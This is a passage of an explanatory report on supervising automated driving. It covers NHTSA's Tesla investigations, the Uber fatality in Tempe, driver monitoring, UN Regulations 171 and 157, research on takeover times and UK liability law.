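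Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and a day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminated the problem with glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the detection update or which cars had it.

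On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall. In the opening document, NHTSA said the crash data raised concerns about both the original software and the update, and that it would examine six more recent incidents.

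The nine crashes show that the detection can fail, but not how often. The list leaves out every drive on which a warning came in time, and it may also leave out some crashes, because Tesla said limitations in its data prevented it from identifying them consistently. To calculate *H* and *F*, the agency needs to know how often the software was right and wrong in both good and poor visibility.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) asks Tesla for its thresholds, its counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses, and the time the software takes to recognise a visibility problem and then to alert the driver. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, and whether changes to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking made it miss more real problems.

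According to the letter, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Quieter alerts can be a sensible response to frequent false alarms, but a driver looking out of the windscreen may not notice a silent yellow message. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change and what tests it did on drivers' ability to respond.

Drivers may also have had reason to discount the alert. The letter quotes a Tesla post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, saying that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities or that they were responsible for stepping in.

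Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's 24 questions, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on driver alerts and on reducing false alarms. The public may never see the answers. Earlier in the inquiry, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that Tesla had requested confidentiality for an entire response, so there was no public version. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the inquiry as an engineering analysis, which is not a finding that the cars are defective.

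A car cannot warn its driver about a limit that its software fails to detect. Drivers therefore need some rules that do not depend on the car, such as taking over whenever the sun is low enough to make them squint. Designers should also avoid any green light or message that suggests all is well, because it would stay on during the failures that the software misses.

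## Keeping a supervising driver attentive

A supervising driver has to catch whatever the software misses, including failures that set off no warning, and she has to stay ready even though she seldom needs to intervene. Carmakers try to keep her attentive with driver monitoring, which uses sensors and software to assess whether she is paying attention. Monitoring can stop her from looking away for long, but it is much less effective at making her expect trouble.

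### Why people stop watching

Researchers call this loss of attention automation complacency. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined it after a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes complacency as a drop in performance when someone monitors automation less closely than the job requires. The report cites examples from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship, and notes that people miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare.

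A driver who glances at her phone is often right about the risk of that one glance, although the word "complacency" suggests carelessness. The invented feature from the first section makes one dangerous error every 20,000 kilometres, or every 182 hours at 110 kilometres per hour. The chance that an error begins during a particular five-second glance is therefore about 1 in 131,000. If she takes 20 such glances an hour, she is looking away less than 3% of the time. But if all 100,000 owners in the example did the same, about 1,400 of the 50,000 errors they would face each year would begin while the driver was looking away.

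Other drivers face forward while their minds wander, or watch the road attentively but assume that the car will deal with whatever they see.

### Looking at the hazard without acting

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers had to supervise a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders to supervise had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking straight at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent these crashes.

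With so few drivers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. It may also be lower on public roads, because volunteers on a test track may assume that the organisers would prevent a real collision, and some may have thought a bag was not worth avoiding. The experiment is still important because it shows that drivers can watch the road without understanding that they need to act. These drivers saw the object but expected the car to handle it, and realised too late that it would not. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to act.

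*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, compared how people responded to hazards such as a pedestrian approaching the road. When driving manually, most responded before the hazard had fully developed. With hands-off Level 2 automation, they began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and came closer to a collision. There was no consistent difference in how soon they first looked at the hazard, so the delay seems to have come mostly after they had seen it.

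In the earlier joint error calculation, such drivers add to *m*, the share of errors the driver misses, even though an eye-tracking camera would have rated them attentive.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo belonging to Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was meant to eventually drive without help on mapped routes, but it was still being tested, so an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it, much as a Level 2 driver would. The timeline comes from the NTSB's analysis of the car's data and cabin video.

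| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Was travelling at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar but classified her as a vehicle | Was looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", losing track of her earlier movement at each change | Was looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside its path | Was looking down |
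| 1.5 | Found an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Was looking down |
| 1.2 | Determined that a collision was imminent and suppressed braking for one second | Was looking down, then looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer left |
| 0 | Hit the pedestrian at 39 mph | Braked 0.7 seconds later |

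The software could not recognise the woman as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

The operator had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, which was streaming a television show. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time.

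The Uber operator had completed at least three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the company had rewarded her for her overall performance a few months earlier. The NTSB found that neither fatigue nor impairment played a part. She deliberately broke company rules by streaming a show, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause of the crash. But it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

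Uber had removed or weakened several safeguards that could have made up for an inattentive operator:

- **The second person.** Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, after a new tablet had made recording easier.
- **Volvo's emergency braking.** Uber switched it off during autonomous driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others.
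- **Uber's own emergency braking.** To avoid hard braking for false alarms, the software waited a second after identifying an emergency. It would not then brake hard if that could only reduce the force of the impact.
- **Cabin video.** Supervisors rarely watched it. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, so managers knew about the problem, but investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings.

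Each engineering decision had a reasonable explanation, but together they left one bored person as almost the only protection. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited the driver's shift at the wheel to four hours. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and reported it to a supervisor.

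This operator was a paid professional who had, at least on paper, training and supervision that private owners lack, and still watched television at the wheel. An instruction in the owner's manual to stay alert is therefore unlikely to keep millions of private owners attentive.

### NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot

The most complete evidence about owners comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. According to Digital Trends, NHTSA opened it in August 2021 after 11 crashes at emergency scenes marked by flares, cones or warning lights. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA22002, in June 2022.

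NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closes that analysis, covers 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. The agency set aside 489 of them, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant. The 489 also include 75 crashes involving a test version of FSD (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024), so the findings concern Autopilot alone. The other 467 crashes fell into three types.

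| Type | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane | 145 | None listed |
| The driver unintentionally switched off the steering by moving the wheel, and the car left the road | 111 | None listed |

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to someone watching the road. It was visible for ten seconds or more in 19 cases, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in 8. At 110 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 153 metres in five seconds. The driver in the previous section's example needed 113 metres to react and stop, so the drivers who had at least five seconds, more than half of the 109, probably had time to stop.

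In 135 crashes where the data showed the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. In a fatal crash in July 2023, a Tesla Model Y on a highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time.

Drivers had these crashes even though they had satisfied Tesla's monitoring at the time. The monitoring was therefore measuring something other than attention.

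Crash files are a biased sample, however. They leave out every occasion when an alert driver stepped in, and people in ordinary cars also run into things they should have seen. The investigation therefore does not establish that driving with Autopilot was more dangerous than driving without it. NHTSA acknowledged that gaps in Tesla's data left the true crash rate uncertain. Tesla mostly received automatic reports of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags go off in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Tesla's published crash rates usually count only crashes that set off these devices, so they can't show whether Autopilot was more dangerous either.

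NHTSA based its case on the circumstances of the crashes and a comparison with other carmakers' Level 2 systems. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas other cars paused their lane centring and resumed it afterwards. Tesla's design discouraged drivers from taking part and left some of them in a car that still controlled its speed but no longer steered. Investigators studied 55 crashes of this kind in detail, and in 43 of them the driver had overridden the steering less than five seconds before the crash.

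NHTSA concluded that Tesla had paired a "weak driver engagement system" with permissive software, which led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. The evidence supports that finding well, because the finding concerns whether the safeguards worked and does not depend on the overall crash rate.

#### The recall and the question of whether it worked

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V838, covering 2,031,220 vehicles. Digital Trends reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled the cars voluntarily. The remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching the steering feature on and off, added checks on the driver, and let the car suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

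On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, RQ24009, into whether the remedy was adequate. Cars with the update had crashed, and the agency's own tests of updated cars had raised concerns. In the document opening the query, NHTSA also said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Digital Trends' October 2026 timeline of the federal investigations lists the query's opening but no outcome. Tesla delivered the new software to about two million cars, but until NHTSA publishes an outcome, the recall provides little evidence of whether their drivers now watch the road.

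#### The Benavides verdict

A Florida jury considered the same issue in a case about a single crash. In April 2019, a man driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that he alone was responsible.

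In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed a third, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Digital Trends.

The verdict shows that a carmaker can be liable for misuse it could have foreseen. It doesn't excuse people who look away, since the jury gave most of the blame to the driver. The verdict is weaker evidence about safety than NHTSA's review because the jurors heard about one crash and had to decide between two sides.

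### How driver monitoring works

The older kind of driver-monitoring sensor measures the twisting force on the steering wheel, though some cars use a touch-sensitive rim instead. A force sensor can miss a hand resting lightly on the wheel on a straight road, so drivers learn to nudge the wheel from time to time. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a 2024 interview study, one Tesla driver said it was hard to show the car that his hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. Switching it off by accident can be dangerous, judging by NHTSA's 111 accidental overrides. Even a perfect hand sensor would not detect that the driver was reading a message.

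A camera aimed at the driver's face can estimate where the eyes or head are pointing and whether the eyes are closed. This is a much closer measure of attention, though the drivers in Victor's study would have passed such a check. Tesla has used a cabin camera as its main monitor since 2024, but according to the owner's manual, as cited by Digital Trends, it does not monitor the driver in some conditions, including poor lighting. The steering sensor remains as a second check, but a determined driver can defeat either kind of monitoring.

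The software then applies a gaze rule, which sets how long the driver may look away. The Tempe video helps show what different limits would do. In about the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds.

| Time allowed before an alert | Alerts in the last three minutes | Warning before impact during the final glance |
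|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 7 | About 3 seconds |
| 5 seconds | At most 7 | About 1 second, as she was already looking up |
| 7 seconds | 0 | None |

The NTSB calculated that an operator who braked hard two seconds before impact could have stopped in time. A three-second limit would have left the operator one second to look up, understand the situation and brake, which is barely enough. The earlier alerts would probably have helped more, because few people would keep watching a show through a chime every 25 seconds. A shorter limit would give false alarms to drivers checking a mirror or a side road. A sensible rule therefore also adds up short glances, since 16 of the operator's 23 glances lasted less than three seconds.

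If the driver keeps looking away, the alerts escalate. A car might begin with a light, add a chime, then vibrate the seat or pulse the brakes, and finally slow down with its hazard lights on. After repeated warnings, some cars lock the driver out of the feature for a time. One driver in the interview study described forgetting to nudge the wheel during a phone call, and said the car beeped and then would "kick you out". Lockout works mainly as a deterrent, because by then the driver has already been inattentive for some time. The threat is also credible only if the company means it. Digital Trends reports that when someone asked Elon Musk in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every American state, and a driver who has read his answer has less reason to take the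 alerts seriously.

Carmakers can also limit where the feature works, a safeguard that does not depend on the driver's attention. A car can use its map to refuse to switch the feature on where traffic crosses the road, like the one at Warrenton, and can switch lane centring off, after fair warning, when the road is slippery. The 145 loss-of-grip crashes happened in conditions in which Tesla recommended against using Autopilot but the car still allowed it. Tight limits do take away help that drivers may value, for example on an unmapped but easy road, but the loss is modest on roads where the car is known to miss things that kill people.

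#### IIHS ratings and UN Regulation 171

Two sets of requirements cover most of these steps. IIHS published its first ratings of Level 2 safeguards in March 2024. To earn a good rating, a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its alerts quickly, and slow the car and lock her out of the system if she does not respond. It must also let her steer without switching itself off, and refuse to work if she has unfastened her seat belt or turned off emergency braking. None of the 14 systems earned a good rating. Lexus's Teammate was acceptable, systems from General Motors and Nissan were marginal, and the other 11, including Autopilot and FSD, were poor. IIHS tested both Tesla systems with software from before the recall, so the ratings are weak evidence about Tesla's current monitoring.

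UN Regulation 171, which the United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted in the same month, also requires the car to detect when a driver has disengaged, issue escalating warnings and stop safely if she does not respond. New cars must comply with it to be approved in countries that apply it, which include those of the European Union but not the United States.

| | IIHS ratings | UN Regulation 171 |
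|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help buyers compare cars | Set a minimum for sale |
| If a system falls short | The carmaker gets a bad rating and can go on selling it | Authorities can refuse approval |
| Main strength | Shows which systems exceed the minimum | Covers every new system of this kind |
| Main weakness | Carmakers can ignore it | Gives carmakers little reason to exceed the minimum |

The regulation protects other road users better, because they have no say in which car a driver buys. But both mostly assess design features, such as whether a chime sounds in time, and neither directly measures how many of the car's errors its drivers miss. A regulator could add a test like Victor's, in which ordinary drivers use the system for half an hour and then meet an obstacle that it does not react to.

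Another approach is to have the person drive, with automation as a backup. De Winter and others at Delft University of Technology tested versions of this with 91 people in a simulator, turning on automated control when an eye tracker detected that the driver was distracted. The car gave no signal when the backup was active, so that drivers would have less opportunity to rely on it. This approach avoids asking people to supervise a machine, which they tend to do poorly, but it gives up much of what buyers pay for because they have to keep driving.

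### Sleeping drivers in 2026

By 2026, the most visible sign of overtrust was drivers who appeared to be asleep. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that NBC News found 43 videos of people apparently sleeping at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. On 10 September, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited the videos in a letter to the transport secretary and asked whether NHTSA had tested how well Tesla's safeguards work when the camera cannot see the driver properly.

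NBC also found 13 California drivers whom police had fined for such misuse, according to the Russian-language article *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026). In a clear example of automation complacency, one owner admitted sleeping while FSD drove and explained that the system had improved.

The videos are poor evidence of how often drivers fall asleep. ClubAlfa's *Tesla, automobilisti sorpresi a dormire mentre l’auto continua a viaggiare* (2026) points out that the authorities have not verified them. A driver may be pretending, and a rising number of videos may reflect more FSD users or more people with cameras. But if even a few are genuine, the monitoring failed to keep those drivers awake, and sleep ought to be easier to detect than a wandering mind.

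Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái* reports that Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that some Teslas display when they detect drowsiness. The message tells drivers to stay focused while using FSD, and he argued that a tired driver could take this as a suggestion to switch FSD on. Tesla could survey drivers to find out whether they interpret it that way, using the same kind of survey it should use for a capability statement. A clearer message would tell the driver to stop and rest.

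#### The Fairfield crash

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into closed lanes on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. The two officers inside were dealing with an earlier fatal crash. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026) reports that flares, cones and flashing lights marked the scene. Both officers suffered serious injuries and were later released from the hospital, according to NDTV's *Sleeping Driver Using Tesla's Self-Driving Mode Crashes Into Police Car* (2026).

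The 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on. So far, only his statement supports this. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into police car in California, two officers injured* reports that the highway patrol has not identified the model or software version, and that investigators expect the car's logs to show whether FSD was active. Sukheja's *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep* adds that the authorities had not announced any charges.

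The crash's implications for driver monitoring depend on those logs. If FSD was on and the man was asleep, the software drove through a marked closure and the monitoring failed to wake him or stop the car in time. If FSD was off, he fell asleep while driving, as people do in every kind of car. He may also have overridden the system without realising it.

#### Why the logs matter

A crash in Katy, Texas, shows how misleading a driver's account can be. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver reported that a driver-assistance system had been engaged, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* adds that he told police he had passed out. Anyone relying on these statements would probably have blamed the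 software.

Within days, Tesla's head of self-driving said that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. On 15 July, the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirmed from data recovered from the car that the driver had engaged FSD and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

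Fortune (2026) took this to suggest that the software was not to blame, which is a reasonable but limited inference. The Next Web's summary went too far in stating that the NTSB had found the driver to be the cause, because the NTSB's report is preliminary and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. A log can show that the driver pressed the accelerator, but not whether the driver was unconscious, mistook the pedal for the brake or wanted to go faster. The log doesn't settle legal responsibility either, since the jury in Benavides held Tesla partly responsible even though the driver was pressing the accelerator.

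NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was in use, according to The Straits Times. To judge the monitoring in such cases, investigators need the pedal and steering data, but they also need to know whether the camera could see the driver, when each alert began, and how the driver responded. Tesla was right about the accelerator in Texas, but the public could be confident of that only after an independent agency examined the data.

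## Handing control back to a driver who was not watching

A Level 3 driver may read her email while the car drives, provided she takes over when it alerts her. For most of the trip she is right to rely on it completely, but she must stop relying on it within seconds of a takeover request. Because she isn't watching the road, she also depends on the car to detect when it is reaching its limits and alert her in time.

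### The steps of a takeover

Suppose she is reading on a tablet when the car loses sight of the lane markings.

1. **Request.** The car shows a message and sounds a chime.
2. **Perception.** She notices the signal and looks up.
3. **Hands and feet.** She puts down the tablet, grips the wheel and finds the pedals.
4. **Understanding.** She works out where the other vehicles are, how fast they are moving and what she needs to do.
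5. **Steady control.** She steers or brakes, and keeps correcting until the car is on a stable course.

A driver may grip the wheel before she understands what is ahead, and long before she has steady control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, measure takeover time from the request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, to the driver's first intervention, such as braking, steering or pressing a button. A driver who jerks the wheel after two seconds therefore has a short takeover time but may still crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, acknowledge that the analysis covered how quickly people took over, but not how well.

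### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants and obtained 520 average takeover times. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton's earlier review of 25 studies found a mean of 2.96 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.96 seconds. These spreads mostly reflect differences between group averages, so individual drivers vary even more.

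The table shows how much the average changed when researchers compared two conditions within the same experiment.

| Condition | Compared with | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | Less time | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device | Not holding one | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed | Alert, with no other task | +1.19 seconds (few experiments) |
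| Other traffic | No traffic | +0.49 seconds (few experiments) |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | No other task | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover | First takeover | −1.00 second |
| Request by sound or vibration | Request by a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds (few experiments) |

Average takeover times are hard to interpret because drivers tend to take longer when they have more time. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took almost 20 seconds on average, but they may not have needed that long. A very short time from an urgent experiment may show only how fast someone can grab a wheel. In their reviews, Radlmayr and Bengler considered less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and Walch and colleagues thought 10 seconds seemed adequate, though the time needed depends on the driver's state and the situation.

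Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Volunteers in a simulator also expect something to happen within the hour, whereas an owner may have gone weeks without a request to take over. People responded one second faster the second time, so surprise probably slows them down, and owners may be slower than these averages suggest.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

A company that knows only the average takeover time cannot tell how many drivers will respond too late. Suppose it tests two warnings. Takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds for warning A, and 3.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds for warning B. Both sets of times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses.

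If the car can continue for only 7 seconds, about 1 driver in 47 responds too late with warning A, compared with about 1 in 1,400 with warning B. Warning B is therefore much safer, even though drivers respond to it more slowly on average. Allowing 10 seconds would reduce late responses to warning A to about 1 in 370.

In real experiments, the average takeover time and its spread tend to rise together. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between them, so a condition that slows the average driver, such as holding a phone, probably delays the slowest drivers even more. Martens and Zhang also note that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. We can learn little about a driver who has fallen asleep from even a good estimate of that distribution, because nearly all the volunteers were awake.

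At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers 36.1 metres a second, or about 361 metres in 10 seconds. In the table, the car keeps its speed for 10 seconds after the request, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared because nobody has responded.

| Speed | Distance in an average takeover (2.72 seconds) | Distance in 10 seconds | Distance while braking | Total if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
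| 60 km/h | 45 m | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 72 m | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 98 m | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the main international rules for this kind of system and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It covers cars that keep to their lane without supervision on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited such systems to 60 kilometres per hour. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130, but a car may exceed 60 only if it can change lanes to reach a safer stopping place if the driver does not respond.

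| Time after the request begins | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Give a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, stop any entertainment on its own screens, and keep driving |
| Within 4 seconds | Strengthen the warning and include a signal that the driver can feel |
| No earlier than 10 seconds | Begin a stopping manoeuvre if the driver has not responded |
| During the manoeuvre | Use its hazard lights, normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and stop in the safest place it can reach |
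| After stopping | Stay there until someone drives it away, and keep the system off until the next engine start |

After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping at once, so the driver may not get her 10 seconds.

When the car is approaching a predictable limit, such as a motorway exit, it must signal the driver to take over early enough to stop before that point without the driver's help. At 130 kilometres per hour, under the table's assumptions, it must signal at least 524 metres before the exit. For unexpected roadworks or bad weather, it must signal as soon as it detects the problem.

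The regulation requires the car to be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and to keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over. In nearly half of the conditions that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, the experimenters set a deadline at which the car would hit something. Those experiments therefore exaggerate the danger of a slow response in a car that meets the regulation, though they remain relevant if the car fails to detect an obstacle.

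The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It requests a takeover if she leaves her seat for more than a second or unfastens her seat belt. It must also detect at least two signs that she is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the previous 30 seconds. If it can't, it must warn her immediately, and request a takeover if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

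A driver who falls asleep could therefore travel for 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the request, 10 more before the car starts to brake, and about 9 while it stops. At 130 kilometres per hour, she would cover about 2.1 kilometres. The car drives itself throughout, so her sleep is dangerous mainly if the car meets something it cannot handle.

The rule on entertainment applies to the car's own screens but not to the phone in the driver's hand, although handheld devices cause some of the longest delays. The car's check of whether she is ready is also limited. If she takes the wheel after a request, the car can count her as attentive because she is looking at the road, but 28% of the test-track drivers in the previous section hit the object in front of them despite looking at the road.

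When the system switches off, the regulation lets the car reduce its steering support gradually, but not switch automatically to lane centring or another feature that continuously steers or controls speed. This deals well with the likely mistake of continuing to depend on a Level 2 feature that the driver never chose to turn on.

### When the person in the driving seat becomes responsible

British law will give the driver time to take over before she becomes responsible for the driving. The part of the Automated Vehicles Act on *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024) makes a person the "user-in-charge" when an authorised self-driving feature is on and she is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it. If the car then speeds or runs a red light, she does not commit the offence. This immunity covers only how the car drives, so she can still break the law by being drunk or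 having no licence.

The driver's immunity ends only when the time for responding to a valid takeover request runs out. Under section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers must set requirements meant to ensure that she has long enough to prepare and take control, and that the car drives safely and legally in the meantime. The car must also alert her when the time is up and deal safely with the situation if she does nothing. The Act doesn't specify a number of seconds, but the law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Department for Transport has raised the possibility of a minimum interval.

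The Act also covers two situations in which ending her immunity at the deadline would be unfair:

- **The car stops badly.** If she does not respond and the car breaches its requirements for dealing safely with that, she keeps her immunity for the offence that results.
- **She inherits a problem.** If she takes over when the car is already heading too fast towards stopped traffic, she is not guilty of an offence that the car's driving causes, unless her own driving afterwards falls below what could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

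The driver's immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or where the car is parked after she chooses to leave it. She also loses the immunity if she tampers with the car to use the self-driving feature where the government has not authorised its use.

To claim immunity in court, the driver has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that her time to respond had not run out. She will probably need the car's records, and UN Regulation 157 requires cars to store data on the interactions between driver and system. But the immunity can't protect anyone until the government starts authorising vehicles, which the law firm CMS expects in the second half of 2027.

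### Does trusting the car more make drivers slower?

In the 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues, people whose introduction to the automation had raised their trust in it were slower to take over. A Korean simulator study, *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), found no significant delay as trust grew.

Its 26 participants were students with an average age of 23. They practised for five minutes, including one takeover. While the car drove, they tapped targets on a mounted tablet. They then had to take over for a disabled vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a pedestrian crossing illegally, always in that order. The researchers told them to do as well as possible at the tapping task and to take over as quickly as possible when asked. Participants rated their trust after the practice and after each takeover.

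By the third takeover, trust had risen by 1.37 points on a seven-point scale in the half of participants who started with less trust, and by 0.69 points in the other half. Participants also tapped more targets per second than at the start. Their reaction times did not change significantly and did not differ between the two halves. The 90% confidence interval for the change in reaction time between the first and fourth takeovers runs from 0.21 seconds faster to 0.47 seconds slower, which would add 17 metres of travel at 130 kilometres per hour.

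The researchers describe the increase in trust as calibration, but their study cannot show that trust moved closer to what the car could do. To show that, they would have needed to vary the car's reliability, for example by making some requests late, and check whether trust fell. People also usually get faster with repetition, so practice may have hidden a delay caused by trust. Körber's experiment is better evidence of causation because it deliberately changed people's trust. The Korean results are mildly reassuring about young drivers who have practised and expect a request, but they don't show how an owner would respond after a month without one.

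### Mercedes Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz became the first carmaker to offer Level 3 in the United States when it launched Drive Pilot there on the EQS and S-Class in late 2023, according to Dnistran in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. The news aggregator Particle.news reports that it worked only on mapped motorways in places such as Germany, California and Nevada. It needed daylight, clear weather, readable lane markings and often a vehicle ahead to follow, and it cost about $2,500 a year. Mercedes told Carscoops that Drive Pilot could reach 95 kilometres per hour in Germany but only 60 in the United States. MBUSA (2025), the company's American arm, announced an update that made the system available in more situations, including certain construction zones.

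Most of these limits are easy for a driver to understand, and a low speed makes an unanswered request less dangerous. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car in the table stops within about 201 metres. But a narrow operating domain can cause more handovers, because a rain shower or the end of a traffic jam may trigger another request.

The British immunity would not have protected a Drive Pilot owner in Germany or the United States, who would have had to rely on local law and whatever Mercedes had promised. Before looking away from the road, anyone who buys a Level 3 car should find out who pays and who could be prosecuted if it crashes while driving itself.

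electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (January 2026) reported that the company was pausing Level 3. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the facelifted S-Class, and EVMagz expected the same for the updated EQS. According to WardsAuto, American buyers of the new S-Class get what Mercedes calls a "Level 2++" system, which they have to supervise.

### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

The argument for skipping Level 3 is that a car that always stops safely when nobody responds does not need the driver for safety, so it is already close to Level 4. If the car can't always stop safely, someone's life may depend on a driver who is reading, and Bainbridge's rule would count against building it.

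However, automatic stopping may be safe enough for occasional use but not as the response to every takeover request. Suppose one automatic stop in 1,000 leads to a serious crash, for instance because the car stops in a motorway lane. If the car stopped at every request, there would be 100 serious crashes per 100,000 requests. If drivers answered 99% of requests and always took over well, the car would stop only 1,000 times, and there would be one serious crash.

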